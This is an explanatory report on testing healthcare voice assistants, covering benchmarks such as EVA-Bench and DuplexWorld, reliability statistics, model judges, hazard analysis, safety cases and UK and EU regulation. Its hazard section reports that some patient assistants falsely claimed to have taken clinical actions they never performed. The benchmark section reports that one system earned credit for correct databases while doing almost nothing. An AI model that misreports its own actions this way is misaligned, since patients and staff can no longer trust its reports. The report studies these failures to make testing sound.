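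The simulated caller is itself a cascade of a speech recogniser, GPT-5.1 and a synthetic voice. It works from the assistant's speech, whereas the caller in τ-Voice is given the assistant's text. Seven people reviewed 50 of the airline conversations and judged all 50 callers realistic, natural-sounding and faithful to their goals.

Automatic checks then look for caller mistakes in every conversation, because an assistant shouldn't lose marks for lacking a detail the caller never gave. Across four systems, 12.0% of trials had to be run again. Among 714 trials flagged for the caller's behaviour, the caller had ended the call too early in 63.9%, broken its decision rules in 52.9% and left out necessary information in 28.6%. Some trials had more than one problem.

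Rerunning these conversations makes the comparison between assistants fairer but the callers less like real patients, who hang up early, forget details and change their minds. A hospital should keep some of this behaviour in its tests and judge how the assistant responds. For example, if a patient hangs up before agreeing to a change, the assistant should leave the appointment as it was.

### How EVA-Bench decides whether a call succeeded

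To pass on accuracy, a conversation must meet three conditions. First, the database must exactly match the expected result, so any wrong, missing or extra change makes the conversation fail. A program checks this by computing a short code, called a hash, from the actual and expected databases and comparing the two codes.

Second, a language model judges *faithfulness*, meaning whether the assistant kept to its instructions and the information it had. It checks for made-up details in commands, misreported results, broken rules, unresolved ambiguity and other invented claims. An assistant that moved an appointment correctly but skipped a required confirmation could fail. The judge gives a score from 1 to 3, and 2 is enough to pass, so a conversation with minor faults can still pass. 56.4% of conversations passed, but only 24.4% scored 3.

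Third, a model that takes in audio checks whether the assistant spoke the important details correctly. GPT-Realtime-1.5 left off the last digit when reading out a ten-digit identifier, and Sonic 3 pronounced the airport code LAX as "LEX". A conversation passes if at least 95% of the turns the model checks are correct. Requiring 100% did not change the average accuracy scores.

A separate score for the caller's experience covers timing, progress and brevity. On an ordinary turn, a reply gets full marks for timing if it starts between 0.5 and 2 seconds after the caller finishes speaking. The upper limit rises to 3 seconds if the assistant has to use a tool.

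### What the 12 systems scored

Bogavelli and colleagues ran each scenario five times on each system, for 1,065 conversations per system. The table shows six of the 12 systems. The accuracy and experience columns give the share of single attempts that passed, a measure called *pass@1*. The last two columns give the share of scenarios that the system passed on accuracy at least once in five attempts, and the estimated chance that it would pass all five.

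| System | Design | Accuracy | Experience | Accurate at least once | Accurate all five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova-3, GPT-5.4, Sonic 3 | Cascade | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| Scribe, Gemini 3 Flash, Conversational v3 | Cascade | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | Speech-to-speech | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS | Hybrid | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.16 |
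| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | Speech-to-speech | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.13 |
| Whisper, Qwen3.5-27B, Voxtral | Cascade | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.03 |

No system scored above 0.5 on both accuracy and experience, and GPT-Realtime-1.5 came closest. The cascades scored low on experience almost entirely because of timing. Their average timing scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.58, while the speech-to-speech systems scored 0.82 or 0.83, just above the pass mark of 0.8. All the systems used default settings for detecting the end of a turn, so tuning could probably make the cascades faster. A hospital might also accept a slower assistant if it made fewer wrong bookings. But accuracy was poor regardless of timing, since even the best system failed about half its conversations. Newer systems may do better, as they have on τ-Voice.

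Across the seven cascades, transcribing names, codes and other key details correctly correlated strongly (0.93) with completing tasks. Systems that got fewer than 70% of these details right completed 37% of tasks on average, compared with 60% for the rest. Better recognition probably caused part of this difference, but seven is a very small sample, and the systems also used different language models. Two of them shared the Nova-3 recogniser and had similar transcription scores, yet the one with GPT-5.4 completed 61% of tasks and the one with the smaller GPT-5.4-mini completed 47%.

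On average, the speech-to-speech systems broke at least one rule in 78% of conversations, and the cascades in 53%. This comparison is partly misleading because a system that goes silent early has fewer chances to break a rule. One cascade's rate rose from 48% to 63% when Bogavelli and colleagues counted only the conversations it finished.

### Accents and noise

The researchers repeated 90 of the scenarios, three times each, with a French-accented caller, coffee-shop noise, or both. The cascades' average task completion fell by 10 percentage points with the accent, 10 with noise, and 19 with both. The accent caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy in any of the speech-to-speech systems, and their average task completion fell by only 4 points with noise and by no more than 5 with both. For these systems, noise mainly harmed the caller's experience, lowering the average experience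 score by 0.16.

These results favour speech-to-speech systems, but they don't show that they handle accents well in general. The test used only one accent, and the French-accented caller had a different voice from the standard caller, which may explain part of the effect. In τ-Voice, xAI's speech-to-speech system did much worse with synthetic accents. The seven cascades also varied widely, and two were nearly as robust as the speech-to-speech systems.

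### When the correct action is to do nothing

*DUPLEXWORLD* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) tested five speech-to-speech systems in 3,825 simulated conversations. Five of the six settings are telephone lines for banking, insurance, travel, logistics and healthcare. In the sixth, the assistant guides a pedestrian through a city. The healthcare setting is about privacy. A caller may pass the identity check but have no right to see a particular record, and the assistant must then refuse without revealing what the record contains.

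Their results show that judging a call only by the final database can give an assistant credit for doing nothing. Many scenarios require the assistant to refuse a request, so the correct final database is the same as the original. In four of the telephone settings, Amazon's Nova 2 Sonic left the database in the correct state in 34% to 42% of conversations, although it rarely issued the necessary commands. It fully completed at most 3.7% of tasks in any setting. To avoid crediting inaction, Bhosale and colleagues also check, where a scenario calls for it, which commands the system issued and what it told the caller.

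Success also depended heavily on the setting. GPT-Realtime-2.1 completed 20% of banking tasks, 51% of healthcare tasks and 67% of travel tasks. A supplier's score from an airline or a bank therefore poorly predicts how its assistant would do in a hospital. Identity checks were a problem in all the telephone settings because the systems got 17.1% of words wrong when callers gave credentials such as account details.

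### Changed requests and interruptions

Callers often add to a request or interrupt while the assistant is working. *Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated caller who does this at chosen moments, such as while a tool is running or when the assistant reaches a particular item in its answer. Five commercial systems each had 140 conversations with the caller about everyday matters such as travel, cooking and shopping, but none about healthcare. In 699 of the 700 conversations, the caller acted as intended and at the right time.

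In one set of tests, the caller made five requests and then, in some versions, added a sixth, withdrew one or asked for one result first. On average, the systems reported every result they should have in 80% of conversations when nothing changed, but in 59% when the caller added a request. When they failed after an added request, they had usually handled the new request and forgotten an older one. GPT Live 1.0 also failed to drop the unwanted result in 60% of conversations where the caller withdrew a request. A hospital assistant with that fault might go ahead with a cancellation after the patient had changed her mind.

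OpenAI's Realtime 1.5 had the best overall rate of reporting every required result after a change, at 55%. Its rates for each kind of change were 75% to 80%, so the overall figure appears to require success in all three versions of a scenario. The rate for each kind of change comes from only 20 conversations, so a system that succeeds in 15 of them could easily have a true rate anywhere from about 50% to 90%.

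In another set, the caller interrupted while the assistant was reading out a list of results. The systems went back to the list in 74% of conversations on average after a request to pause, but in only 49% after a question, although they answered the question every time. If the patient interrupts a read-back to ask which floor the clinic is on, the assistant may answer her and then never read out the new date. The hospital should test this directly and check that the assistant doesn't treat her "thank you" as approval for a date she hasn't heard.

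### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

If an assistant succeeds in 90% of calls and each call is independent, the chance that five calls in a row all succeed is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

So even with a 90% success rate, about four in ten runs of five calls contain at least one failure.

*Pass^k* measures something slightly different, the chance of succeeding k times at the *same* task. Testers calculate it for each scenario and then take the average. Two assistants with the same overall success rate can have very different results:

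| | Success in each of ten scenarios | Overall success (pass@1) | Five successes at the same task (pass^5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 90% in all ten | 90% | 59% |
| Assistant B | 100% in nine, 0% in one | 90% | 90% |

If five different callers each bring a randomly chosen task, either assistant has a 59% chance of handling all five calls well. But assistant B is easier to make safe, because the hospital can find the task it always fails and send callers with that task to staff. Assistant A can fail on any task, and testing each scenario once would probably find only one of its ten weaknesses.

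In EVA-Bench, the median gap between the rate of passing at least once in five attempts and the rate of passing all five was 0.44 on accuracy. One successful demonstration call is therefore very weak evidence that an assistant is reliable. The true gap may be wider. Bogavelli and colleagues estimate pass^5, the chance of passing all five attempts, by raising each scenario's observed success rate to the fifth power. With only five attempts, this tends to overestimate pass^5. If an assistant had a 50% chance of passing each attempt in every scenario, its true pass^5 would be 3%, but this method would give about 11% on average.

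Bhosale and colleagues avoid this bias by counting groups of attempts. If a system passes four of five attempts at a scenario, there are ten possible groups of three attempts, and four of them contain only passes. Its score for three successes in a row is therefore 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4. Cubing the observed pass rate would have given 0.8³ ≈ 0.51.

With this method, GPT-Realtime-2.1 passed 43.3% of single attempts and had a 21.2% chance of passing three in a row. If every attempt at every scenario had the same chance of success, the chance of passing three in a row would be only about 8% (0.433³). Failures were therefore concentrated in particular scenarios, which makes them easier for developers to find and fix.

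### How many calls it takes to rule out a rare error

Serious errors may be too rare to appear in a test at all. Suppose the assistant handles 3,000 independent calls without a wrong booking. If the true rate of wrong bookings is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The highest rate that is still consistent with it, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.001

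The result therefore supports only a claim that fewer than about 0.1% of bookings are wrong. A hospital with 1,000 calls a day could still have one wrong booking every day. A useful shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of calls:

| Calls with no wrong booking | Highest rate still plausible | Wrong bookings at 1,000 calls a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 a day |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 every ten days |

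If the test finds one wrong booking in 3,000 calls, the highest plausible rate rises to about 0.16%. After fixing the fault, developers need to test the assistant on new calls, because a clean second run of the same calls is weak evidence once they have built the assistant to pass them.

The calls also have to be independent. If testers make 3,000 calls by running 100 scenarios 30 times each, they have tried only 100 kinds of request, and an assistant that handles all of them perfectly could still fail on others. In the worst case, the test is no better than 100 independent calls, and the highest plausible rate is 3%. Similarly, a perfect score on EVA-Bench's 1,065 conversations would not prove that wrong bookings were rare, because they cover only 213 scenarios.

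Inserting errors can make this testing much more efficient. If testers insert 300 independent wrong dates and the safeguards catch them all, the safeguards plausibly miss at most 1% of such errors. If the recogniser gets 4% of dates wrong, the rate of wrong bookings from misheard dates is then at most about 4% × 1% = 0.04%. Testers would need about 7,500 ordinary calls to show the same limit. The estimate holds only if the inserted errors are as hard to catch as real ones, and it doesn't cover errors that nobody thought to insert.

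### Synthetic voices and real speakers

Simulated callers make thousands of test calls affordable, but small choices in the simulation can change the result as much as the choice of assistant does. When Bhosale and colleagues changed only the language model that wrote the caller's words, GPT-Realtime-2.1's success rate ranged from 26.7% to 57.8%. They also found some synthetic voices too quiet for the speech detector at its default setting. One voice got no response in any of 27 sessions. A more sensitive setting largely solved the problem, but a tester who didn't listen to the recordings could easily have blamed the assistant's reasoning or the caller's accent.

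Synthetic speech is also usually easier to recognise than real speech, as the DSTC11 results showed. A synthetic voice with a Scottish accent may lack the hesitations, local words and weak consonants of a real Scottish patient. Bhosale and colleagues warn against treating differences between their synthetic voices as evidence about the people those voices resemble.

A hospital therefore needs tests with real speakers from the groups it serves, including older people and people whose illness affects their speech. All the groups should attempt the same scenarios. DuplexWorld always uses the same voice for a given scenario, so a voice may have a low success rate because its scenarios are harder.

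The hospital also needs enough calls from each group. Suppose 2,900 of 3,000 successful test calls come from people with local accents and 100 from people who speak English as a second language. The overall result supports an error rate below 0.1%, but the 100 calls from the second group support only a rate below 3% for that group. To support a rate below 1%, the hospital would need about 300 successful calls from that group, and from many different people, because ten volunteers making 30 calls each would cover only ten voices.

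### Using a model as the judge

A program can compare two databases exactly, but deciding whether an assistant misled a caller takes judgement. All three tests use language models for at least part of the scoring, so that people don't have to read thousands of transcripts.

To check their judge models, Bogavelli and colleagues had two language experts rate 63 conversations for each measure. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 1 is complete agreement. For faithfulness, the judge's agreement with the experts was 0.84, and the experts' agreement with each other was 0.74. This doesn't show that the model is as reliable as a person, because the experts had seen analyses from three candidate judges, including the one chosen, before giving their own ratings. They didn't know which model had written which analysis, but seeing them could still have drawn their ratings closer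 to the model's. The check on spoken accuracy is more convincing because the experts listened to the audio without seeing the model's answer. The judge's agreement with the experts was 0.78 on that measure, and the experts' agreement with each other was 0.75.

A judge may also favour systems from its own model family, which Bogavelli and colleagues acknowledge as a risk. Bhosale and colleagues used judges that other researchers had validated, but didn't check them again on their own conversations. In the study by He and colleagues, a second model reviewed the first one's work. This can catch some mistakes, but both models may overlook the same kinds of mistake.

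When dangerous mistakes are rare, even an accurate judge flags mostly good calls. Suppose 10 of 1,000 calls contain a dangerous mistake, and the judge flags 90% of bad calls and 5% of good ones. It will flag 9 of the bad calls and about 50 of the 990 good ones, so staff would have to check about 59 calls to find 9 real problems, and would still miss one. To learn what the judge misses, they should also review a random sample of the calls it passed. The hospital doesn't need a judge for anything a program can check directly, such as the saved date or whether a confirmation came before the command.

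### Retesting after a supplier changes a model

If the supplier changes the recogniser or the language model after a hospital has tested the system, 3,000 successful calls with the old version don't show that the new one is safe. The hospital may not know about the change. Bhosale and colleagues found that none of the suppliers in their study returned a dated version of the model through its software connection, so the name can stay the same when the model behind it changes. A contract can require the supplier to give notice of changes and to keep the old version available during testing. The hospital can also run a small fixed set of calls every day and investigate if the results shift.

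For a fair comparison, the old and new versions should handle the same scenarios in the same week, with the same simulated caller and settings. Bogavelli and colleagues point out that their simulated caller depends on a commercial service that may change. If a hospital compares this month's score with one from last spring, it can't tell whether a difference comes from the assistant or the simulated caller.

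The overall score can also hide new faults. Suppose the old and new versions each pass 180 of 200 scenarios, but the new one fixes 10 old failures and introduces 10 others. If the fixed failures were slow replies and the new ones are cancelled appointments, the update has made the assistant more dangerous. Testers should compare the versions scenario by scenario and repeat any scenario where the result changed, because a single different result may be due to chance.

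The amount of retesting should depend on what changed. A new voice mainly requires checks on how the assistant says dates, numbers and medicine names, and some whole calls to check timing. A new language model can affect almost every decision, so the hospital should repeat the inserted-error tests, the simulated calls and the calls by real speakers. After a large change, it should also have staff approve each booking again for a time. The hospital should always keep some scenarios hidden from the supplier, so that the supplier can't tune the assistant to pass them.

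## Hazard analysis and safety cases for healthcare voice systems

Testers can only look for errors that somebody has thought of. So before a hospital decides what to test, it needs a *hazard analysis*, a systematic search for ways the system could harm someone. A hazard is a state that could lead to harm, such as an urgent message waiting in a list of routine ones. After testing, the supplier and the hospital each write a *safety case*, an argument that the system is safe enough to use.

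### Searching stage by stage

Analysts can take each stage of a call and ask what happens if its output is missing, wrong, late or misdirected. For the hospital's booking line, the search might begin like this:

| Stage | Missing | Wrong | Late | Misdirected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-of-turn detection | Assistant never replies | Caller loses the second half of her sentence | She repeats herself, making two requests | Her remark to her child becomes a request |
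| Speech recognition | No text | "Thirteenth" for "thirtieth" | A correction arrives after the model has acted | Background speech enters her transcript |
| Intent and slots | No new date | Cancel instead of move | An old value survives a correction | New date goes into the old date's slot |
| Tool call | Nothing changes | Wrong date booked | Desired time has gone | Another patient's booking changes |
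| Spoken reply or text message | She doesn't know the result | She hears the wrong date | She has already hung up | A stranger receives her details |
| Handover | Nobody answers | The note omits a symptom | Staff read it on Monday | It reaches the wrong clinic |

Many of these failures are harmless. If the recogniser produces no text, the assistant asks again and the caller loses a few seconds. But a late handover can cause serious harm. Suppose a patient rings on a Friday evening to move an appointment and mentions that her eye has hurt since her cataract operation. The assistant leaves an accurate message, but nobody reads it until Monday. If she has an infection inside the eye, it can destroy her sight within days. Analysts who looked only at the software would miss this hazard because all the software worked.

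Lim, He and colleagues (2025), in *MATRIX*, searched in a similar way for hazards in assistants that question patients about symptoms. The team came from the University of York and Ufonia, the company that makes Dora. They listed 17 kinds of patient input, such as small talk or an emergency outside the assistant's remit, and 28 behaviours they expected in response. They then used a set of keywords to work out how an assistant could depart from each behaviour, and identified 40 hazardous scenarios.

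AI developers, a clinician and a safety practitioner refined that list in workshops. Receptionists and patients might have thought of other entries. *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (2026) notes that the list is MATRIX's own and doesn't follow an external risk-management framework, so having 40 entries doesn't show how complete it is.

### Three hazards in full

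Analysts record each hazard in a *hazard log*. These are three entries for the booking line:

| | Appointment cancelled instead of moved | Wrong patient's record opened | Urgent symptom filed as routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | Recogniser drops "don't"; new booking fails after the old one has gone | Misheard details match someone else; software accepts similar names | Assistant has no slot for symptoms; staff see the message late |
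| Harm | Delayed treatment | Loss of privacy; a stranger's appointment changes | Delayed treatment, possibly permanent injury |
| Controls | Read-back of the whole action; book before cancelling; hold the old place for a day | Several identifiers, at least one not spoken; staff take over unless exactly one record matches | Separate software checks each turn for symptoms; immediate transfer to a person |
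| Evidence | Tests that remove "don't" or make the new booking fail | Tests with patients whose details are nearly the same | Test calls in which real speakers mention symptoms in passing |
| Remaining risk | Caller approves a wrong read-back and misses the text message | Twins, or relatives who share a telephone | Caller plays the symptom down; nobody answers the transfer |

The hospital needs numbers to judge the remaining risk. Suppose 1,000 patients a week ask to move an appointment, and the assistant prepares a cancellation instead for 5 of them. If the read-back stops 80% of those commands, one a week gets through. If half of the affected patients then read the text message and reclaim their place within a day, one patient loses an appointment every two weeks. Losing a routine hearing check means a longer wait, but losing an appointment for suspected cancer could be far more serious,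 so the hospital might have staff handle every change for the cancer clinic.

Opening the wrong record can harm someone who isn't on the call and so can't object to a read-back. The risk varies greatly with the caller's name. Suppose 5,000 of a hospital's patients are called Smith. Patients' dates of birth span about 80 × 365 = 29,200 days, so if the recogniser mishears one Smith's date of birth, the chance that the wrong date belongs to another Smith is about one in six. If the assistant also checks a first name that one Smith in 50 shares, only 100 other patients could match, and the chance falls to about one in 300. Checking the caller's phone number would reduce the risk further, because that check doesn't depend on speech recognition.

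The urgent symptom is the hardest of the three to control. A booking assistant doesn't ask about symptoms, so it depends on callers to mention them, often vaguely and halfway through a sentence about dates. Suppose 5 of the week's 1,000 callers mention a symptom that needs same-day attention. A check that catches 90% of them will miss one caller every two weeks on average. If it also flags 5% of the other callers, staff will take about 50 unnecessary calls a week.

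This hazard is worse when the assistant falsely claims to have acted, as in the jigsaw call, because the caller then has no reason to ring again. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of assistants for patients, found that some claimed to have taken clinical actions without issuing the matching command.

### FMEA and STPA

The stage-by-stage search is a simple form of *failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA), which goes back to American military engineering in the 1940s. Analysts list the parts of a system, the ways each can fail and the effects of each failure. Many teams then score every failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores to decide what to fix first. This can rank a less severe failure above a more severe one. For example, a slow reply might score 3 × 8 × 3 = 72 and a missed emergency 10 × 2 × 3 = 60. Teams should therefore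 consider the most severe failures separately, whatever their total score.

*Systems-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts from the other end. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, such as an untreated infection. They then draw who or what controls what, including the patient, the receptionists and the managers as well as the software, and ask four questions about every command or instruction. For the command to cancel an appointment, the answers might be:

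| Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| What if the command doesn't come when it should? | The place goes unused while another patient waits |
| What if it comes when it shouldn't? | A patient who wanted to move her appointment loses it |
| What if it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order? | The old appointment goes before the new one is secure |
| What if it stops too soon or goes on too long? | A patient cancels one session of a weekly course and loses the rest |

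Finally, the analysts work out how each unsafe command could arise even if nothing has broken. For example, the assistant might take "thank you" as approval, or a receptionist might assume that the assistant transfers every urgent call while its supplier assumes that she reads every message.

STPA is better at finding failures of this kind, which come from how the parts interact. *When Patients Cut In* (Ellis, Hazel and colleagues, 2026), a study from Ufonia and Newcastle University, gives an example. A simulated patient who had recently had cataract surgery asked about sensitivity to light. The assistant began to reassure her, but she changed the subject before it reached the advice on when to seek urgent help.

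With this interruption, none of the four language models in the study gave the complete advice in any of its 30 trials. Without the interruption, three models gave the complete advice every time, and the fourth gave it in 26 of 30 trials. In a live cascade, each part would have worked as intended: the detector would have detected the patient's speech, the synthesiser would have stopped, and the language model would have answered her new question. An FMEA of the separate parts could therefore easily list no failure. But an STPA analyst who treated the safety advice as an instruction to the patient would have to ask what happens if it stops too soon.

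Such abrupt interruptions seem fairly rare. Ellis and colleagues reviewed 35 cataract follow-up calls from a deployed assistant and found that speakers overlapped at a safety-critical point in 20 of them. Only 3 of the 27 overlaps were abrupt interruptions. In 17, the patient responded at a natural break before the assistant had finished. When the researchers simulated these responses with "okay, thanks", all four models still left out advice more often than they did without it, though the size of the increase varied. The test used text and fast models with reasoning switched off, so the exact rates won't apply to every assistant.

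The argument for STPA here is based on the questions analysts consider when using it, not on a trial comparing it with FMEA on voice assistants. STPA also takes longer than FMEA and produces no failure rates. FMEA remains useful for narrower questions, such as what callers will experience if the commercial recogniser goes offline. A hospital could use STPA to find the hazards and FMEA to check each part that contributes to them.

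### A safety case from top to bottom

A safety case is an argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, together with the evidence. Burr and Leslie (2021), in *Ethical Assurance*, describe the usual way of drawing one, *Goal Structuring Notation* (GSN), which came out of the University of York in the 1990s. A diagram in GSN starts from a top claim, or goal. A strategy divides this into smaller claims, until each is narrow enough for evidence to support it directly. Other boxes hold the context, the assumptions and the justifications. Part of the argument for the booking line might run as follows:

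| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The booking line is acceptably safe for moving and cancelling appointments at this hospital |
| Context | Adult callers, four clinics, opening hours only, named versions of each model |
| Strategy | Show that controls reduce each hazard in the log to an acceptable level |
| Claim A | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests to move an appointment end with a lost appointment |
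| Evidence for A | Inserted-error tests; a supervised trial of 3,000 requests |
| Claim B | Every caller who mentions a symptom reaches a person within two minutes |
| Evidence for B | Test calls by real speakers; records of transfer times |
| Assumption | At least two receptionists are on duty |
| Justification | 1 in 1,000 is no worse than the receptionists' own error rate |

Laying the argument out like this shows where it is weak. If one receptionist is off sick, the assumption is false and claim B may fail, even though the software hasn't changed. The justification requires the hospital to measure how often its receptionists lose appointments, which it may never have done.

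Claim A is also hard to support with a trial, even if it is true. The estimate above was one lost appointment in 2,000 requests, which is within the limit. At that rate, a trial of 3,000 requests would have a 78% chance of including at least one loss, and a single loss would raise the highest plausible rate to about 1 in 600. The hospital would then need a larger trial to support the claim.

### AMLAS and bought-in models

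Another York method, *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (AMLAS, 2021), covers the part of the argument about a component that learns from data, such as the recogniser. It has six stages, each of which produces evidence and a section of the safety case:

| Stage | Question for the recogniser | Who can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Which hazards could a misheard word cause? | Hospital and supplier |
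| Safety requirements | How many spoken dates must it get right, and for which callers? | Hospital and supplier |
| Data | Do the training recordings include such callers and telephone lines? | The model's developer |
| Learning | Why this model and this way of training it? | The model's developer |
| Verification | Does it meet the requirements on new recordings? | Anyone with suitable recordings |
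| Deployment | Does it still meet them in the live assistant, and what happens when it doesn't? | Hospital and supplier |

AMLAS works best when the company writing the safety case has trained the model itself. Many voice assistants use commercial recognisers and language models whose developers publish little about the training data, so the company can offer little evidence about it. More testing on the hospital's own calls can partly make up for this, but only for the version tested.

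AMLAS also covers only the machine-learning component. York's companion method for whole systems, *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments* (SACE), starts from the setting where people will use the system. Lim and colleagues followed SACE when building MATRIX.

### England's two safety standards

In England, two standards govern the clinical safety of health software, including a hospital's booking line. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the hospital or other care provider that uses the product. A manufacturer must manage clinical risks, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer (NHS England, *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*). NHS England asks suppliers for a risk management plan, a hazard log and a safety case report as evidence of compliance (*Clinical Safety*). Suppliers must use the log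 to track each hazard from discovery through to monitoring.

The supplier and the hospital each need to write a safety case because neither knows enough to make the whole argument. The supplier can show how often the assistant transfers callers who mention a symptom, but only the hospital knows whether staff will answer those calls.

The current versions of the standards date from 2018, before assistants used large language models. NHS guidance describes DCB0129 as mandatory, even for a manufacturer that has followed ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. But the law only requires health and care bodies to "have regard to" the standards. Changes to the law in July 2025 and February 2026 allow future versions to impose a duty to comply, including on IT suppliers.

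NHS England began reviewing both standards in December 2024 and accepts that they don't adequately address the risks of artificial intelligence. In 11 focus groups in 2025, participants wanted the standards to remain mandatory but said the means of enforcing them were insufficient. They also said the standards had gaps in their coverage of AI, interactions between complex systems, and monitoring after release. The public consultation closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. NHS England will publish a report on the responses before it revises the standards, so the 2018 versions still apply.

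The standards also predate AMLAS, which the NHS has since highlighted, according to *Version 2 of DCB0129 and DCB0160*, a blog post by the consultancy 8fold Governance.

### When a booking line becomes a medical device

Software that only books appointments is administrative. Under UK law it becomes a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating illness. The line can be hard to draw for an assistant that sorts callers by urgency:

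| What the assistant does | Probable status in the UK |
|---|---|
| Moves an appointment to the date the patient asks for | Not a medical device |
| Transfers everyone who mentions any symptom | Probably not, since a person judges the symptom |
| Asks how bad the pain is and offers today's appointment or next month's | Probably a medical device |
| Tells the patient whether she needs a doctor | Medical device |

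A small change to the instructions could move an assistant from the second row to the third. The hospital might make that change to reduce unnecessary transfers, without realising it had altered the product's legal status.

The scrutiny a medical device receives depends heavily on its risk class. According to NHS guidance, manufacturers can generally certify Class I devices themselves, while an independent approved body assesses the higher classes. Healthwords, which offers advice on matters such as when to see a doctor, describes its product as a Class I device. In July 2026, TORTUS (2026) announced that an approved body had certified its software, which drafts notes during consultations, as Class IIa. The class isn't a simple measure of how much harm a product could do, because a clinician can correct a draft note before anyone acts on it, whereas a patient may act at once on advice from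 a telephone assistant.

The European Union is stricter about software that informs medical decisions. Under Rule 11 of its Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least Class IIa and needs independent assessment. Shankaran, the founder of a company that sells voice assistants, writes that most aren't medical devices but those that triage symptoms can be. The status of systems that contribute to a diagnosis without making it is still open to argument, as *When Are LLMs for Clinical Documentation Considered Medical Devices* (Blatti, 2026) discusses. The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, but a 2026 amendment postponed these to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

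In the United States, a 2016 law excludes software for administrative support, such as appointment scheduling, from the definition of a medical device. It also excludes some software that helps clinicians make decisions, but not software that advises patients. An assistant that tells callers how urgent their symptoms are may therefore count as a medical device and be regulated by the Food and Drug Administration.

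### Dora

Dora is one of the best-documented clinical telephone systems. The version that Kaas and colleagues described in 2023 was a cascade whose conversation model was trained on complete dialogues. Hospital staff booked patients into a Dora clinic as they would into a clinician's, and Dora phoned them. Ufonia, the company that developed Dora, checked the calls afterwards and sent the outcomes to the hospital. For some kinds of call, a clinician also reviewed every outcome. These checks could catch an error only after the call, so their value for an urgent symptom depended on how soon someone did them.

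The cataract results, a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 86%, come from that period. The 95% interval for sensitivity was 85% to 98%, so Dora might have missed 2 to 15 of every 100 patients who needed attention. Of the 742 patients who completed a call in the separate review, 445 (60%) no longer needed an appointment with a clinician after Dora's assessment. This figure measures the time saved, not whether all 445 decisions were right.

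Ufonia had also carried out an FMEA. Kaas and colleagues went beyond safety and built an *ethics assurance case*, which uses GSN to argue that nobody affected by Dora could reasonably object to its use. The argument has to show that benefits, risks and limits on people's autonomy are fairly distributed. In four workshops, they found that the risks to patients had received more attention than those to clinicians. Frontline clinicians had little say in whether to use Dora but might be blamed for its mistakes. Patients who didn't speak English, or who were uncomfortable on the telephone, might get worse care, although shorter waiting times could benefit them too.

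Dora has changed a great deal since then. It now combines large language models with fixed controls, according to the AI Engineer conference page *Shipping AI to a Million Patients Without an A/B Test* (2026). Ufonia made its first American trial call in late 2025, and in April 2026 it reported more than 165,000 patient interactions across more than 22 NHS organisations. These figures show wide use but don't include an error rate. The 94% and 86% figures come from the older design, so they are weak evidence of the new one's accuracy.

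Ufonia's more recent safety evidence comes largely from simulation. Lim and colleagues used a language model to judge 240 artificial conversations, 160 of which contained a hazard. The best judge detected 99.9% of the hazards, compared with 95% for ten clinicians, and both wrongly flagged 16% of the safe conversations. Another language model had written the hazards into the transcripts, which may have made them easier to detect than real ones. The judge also worked from text, so it couldn't have detected errors in Dora's recognition of a patient's speech.

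ZenML's *Safe Deployment of Clinical Conversational AI Through Simulation-Based Testing* (2026), a summary of a talk by a Ufonia engineer, describes simulation as the first step in checking new versions, followed by user testing, supervised evaluation with patients and monitored release. Ufonia has documented 20 to 40 hazards and added interruptions to its existing safety case.

Kaas and colleagues recorded Dora as a Class I device in the UK. Ufonia's *Autonomous telemedicine* entry on Digital Marketplace, the government's procurement site, describes Dora as a registered medical device with a UKCA mark, the UK's mark of conformity, but gives no class. Class I is therefore the latest published class that is easy to find. In the EU, a system that assesses symptoms after surgery would probably be at least Class IIa.

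### Do safety cases make systems safer?

In 2006, an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found in 2009 that the people who prepared it had missed serious dangers, partly because they assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe. Leveson argues more generally that people who set out to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that supports that conclusion. She recommends that they look for ways the system could cause harm instead.

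Defenders reply that a good safety case exposes its reasoning to critics. Burr and Leslie value safety cases for this reason and want developers to start the argument early and revise it as they build the system. A hospital can go further by deciding before a trial which results would stop the launch, and by asking someone outside the project to look for flaws in the argument.

Dora's ethics case partly supports both sides. It included an awkward finding about clinicians that a document written only to justify Dora would probably have left out. But three of its six authors worked for Ufonia, the authors ran the workshops among themselves, and they found no clear ethical bar to using Dora. They presented the results as interim and planned workshops with a wider range of people. A safety case for a hospital's assistant would need to be challenged by outsiders in this way before release.

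A further objection is that safe parts don't necessarily make a safe whole. *Separating Technological and Clinical Safety Assurance for Medical Devices* (Deevy, de Moraes Machado and colleagues, 2023) proposes dividing the argument anyway. For an ultrasound machine that destroys diseased tissue, one safety case would show that the machine delivers energy accurately. A second would rely on the first and show that a particular treatment is safe for patients. This keeps each argument manageable, and the manufacturer can reuse the first case for other treatments.

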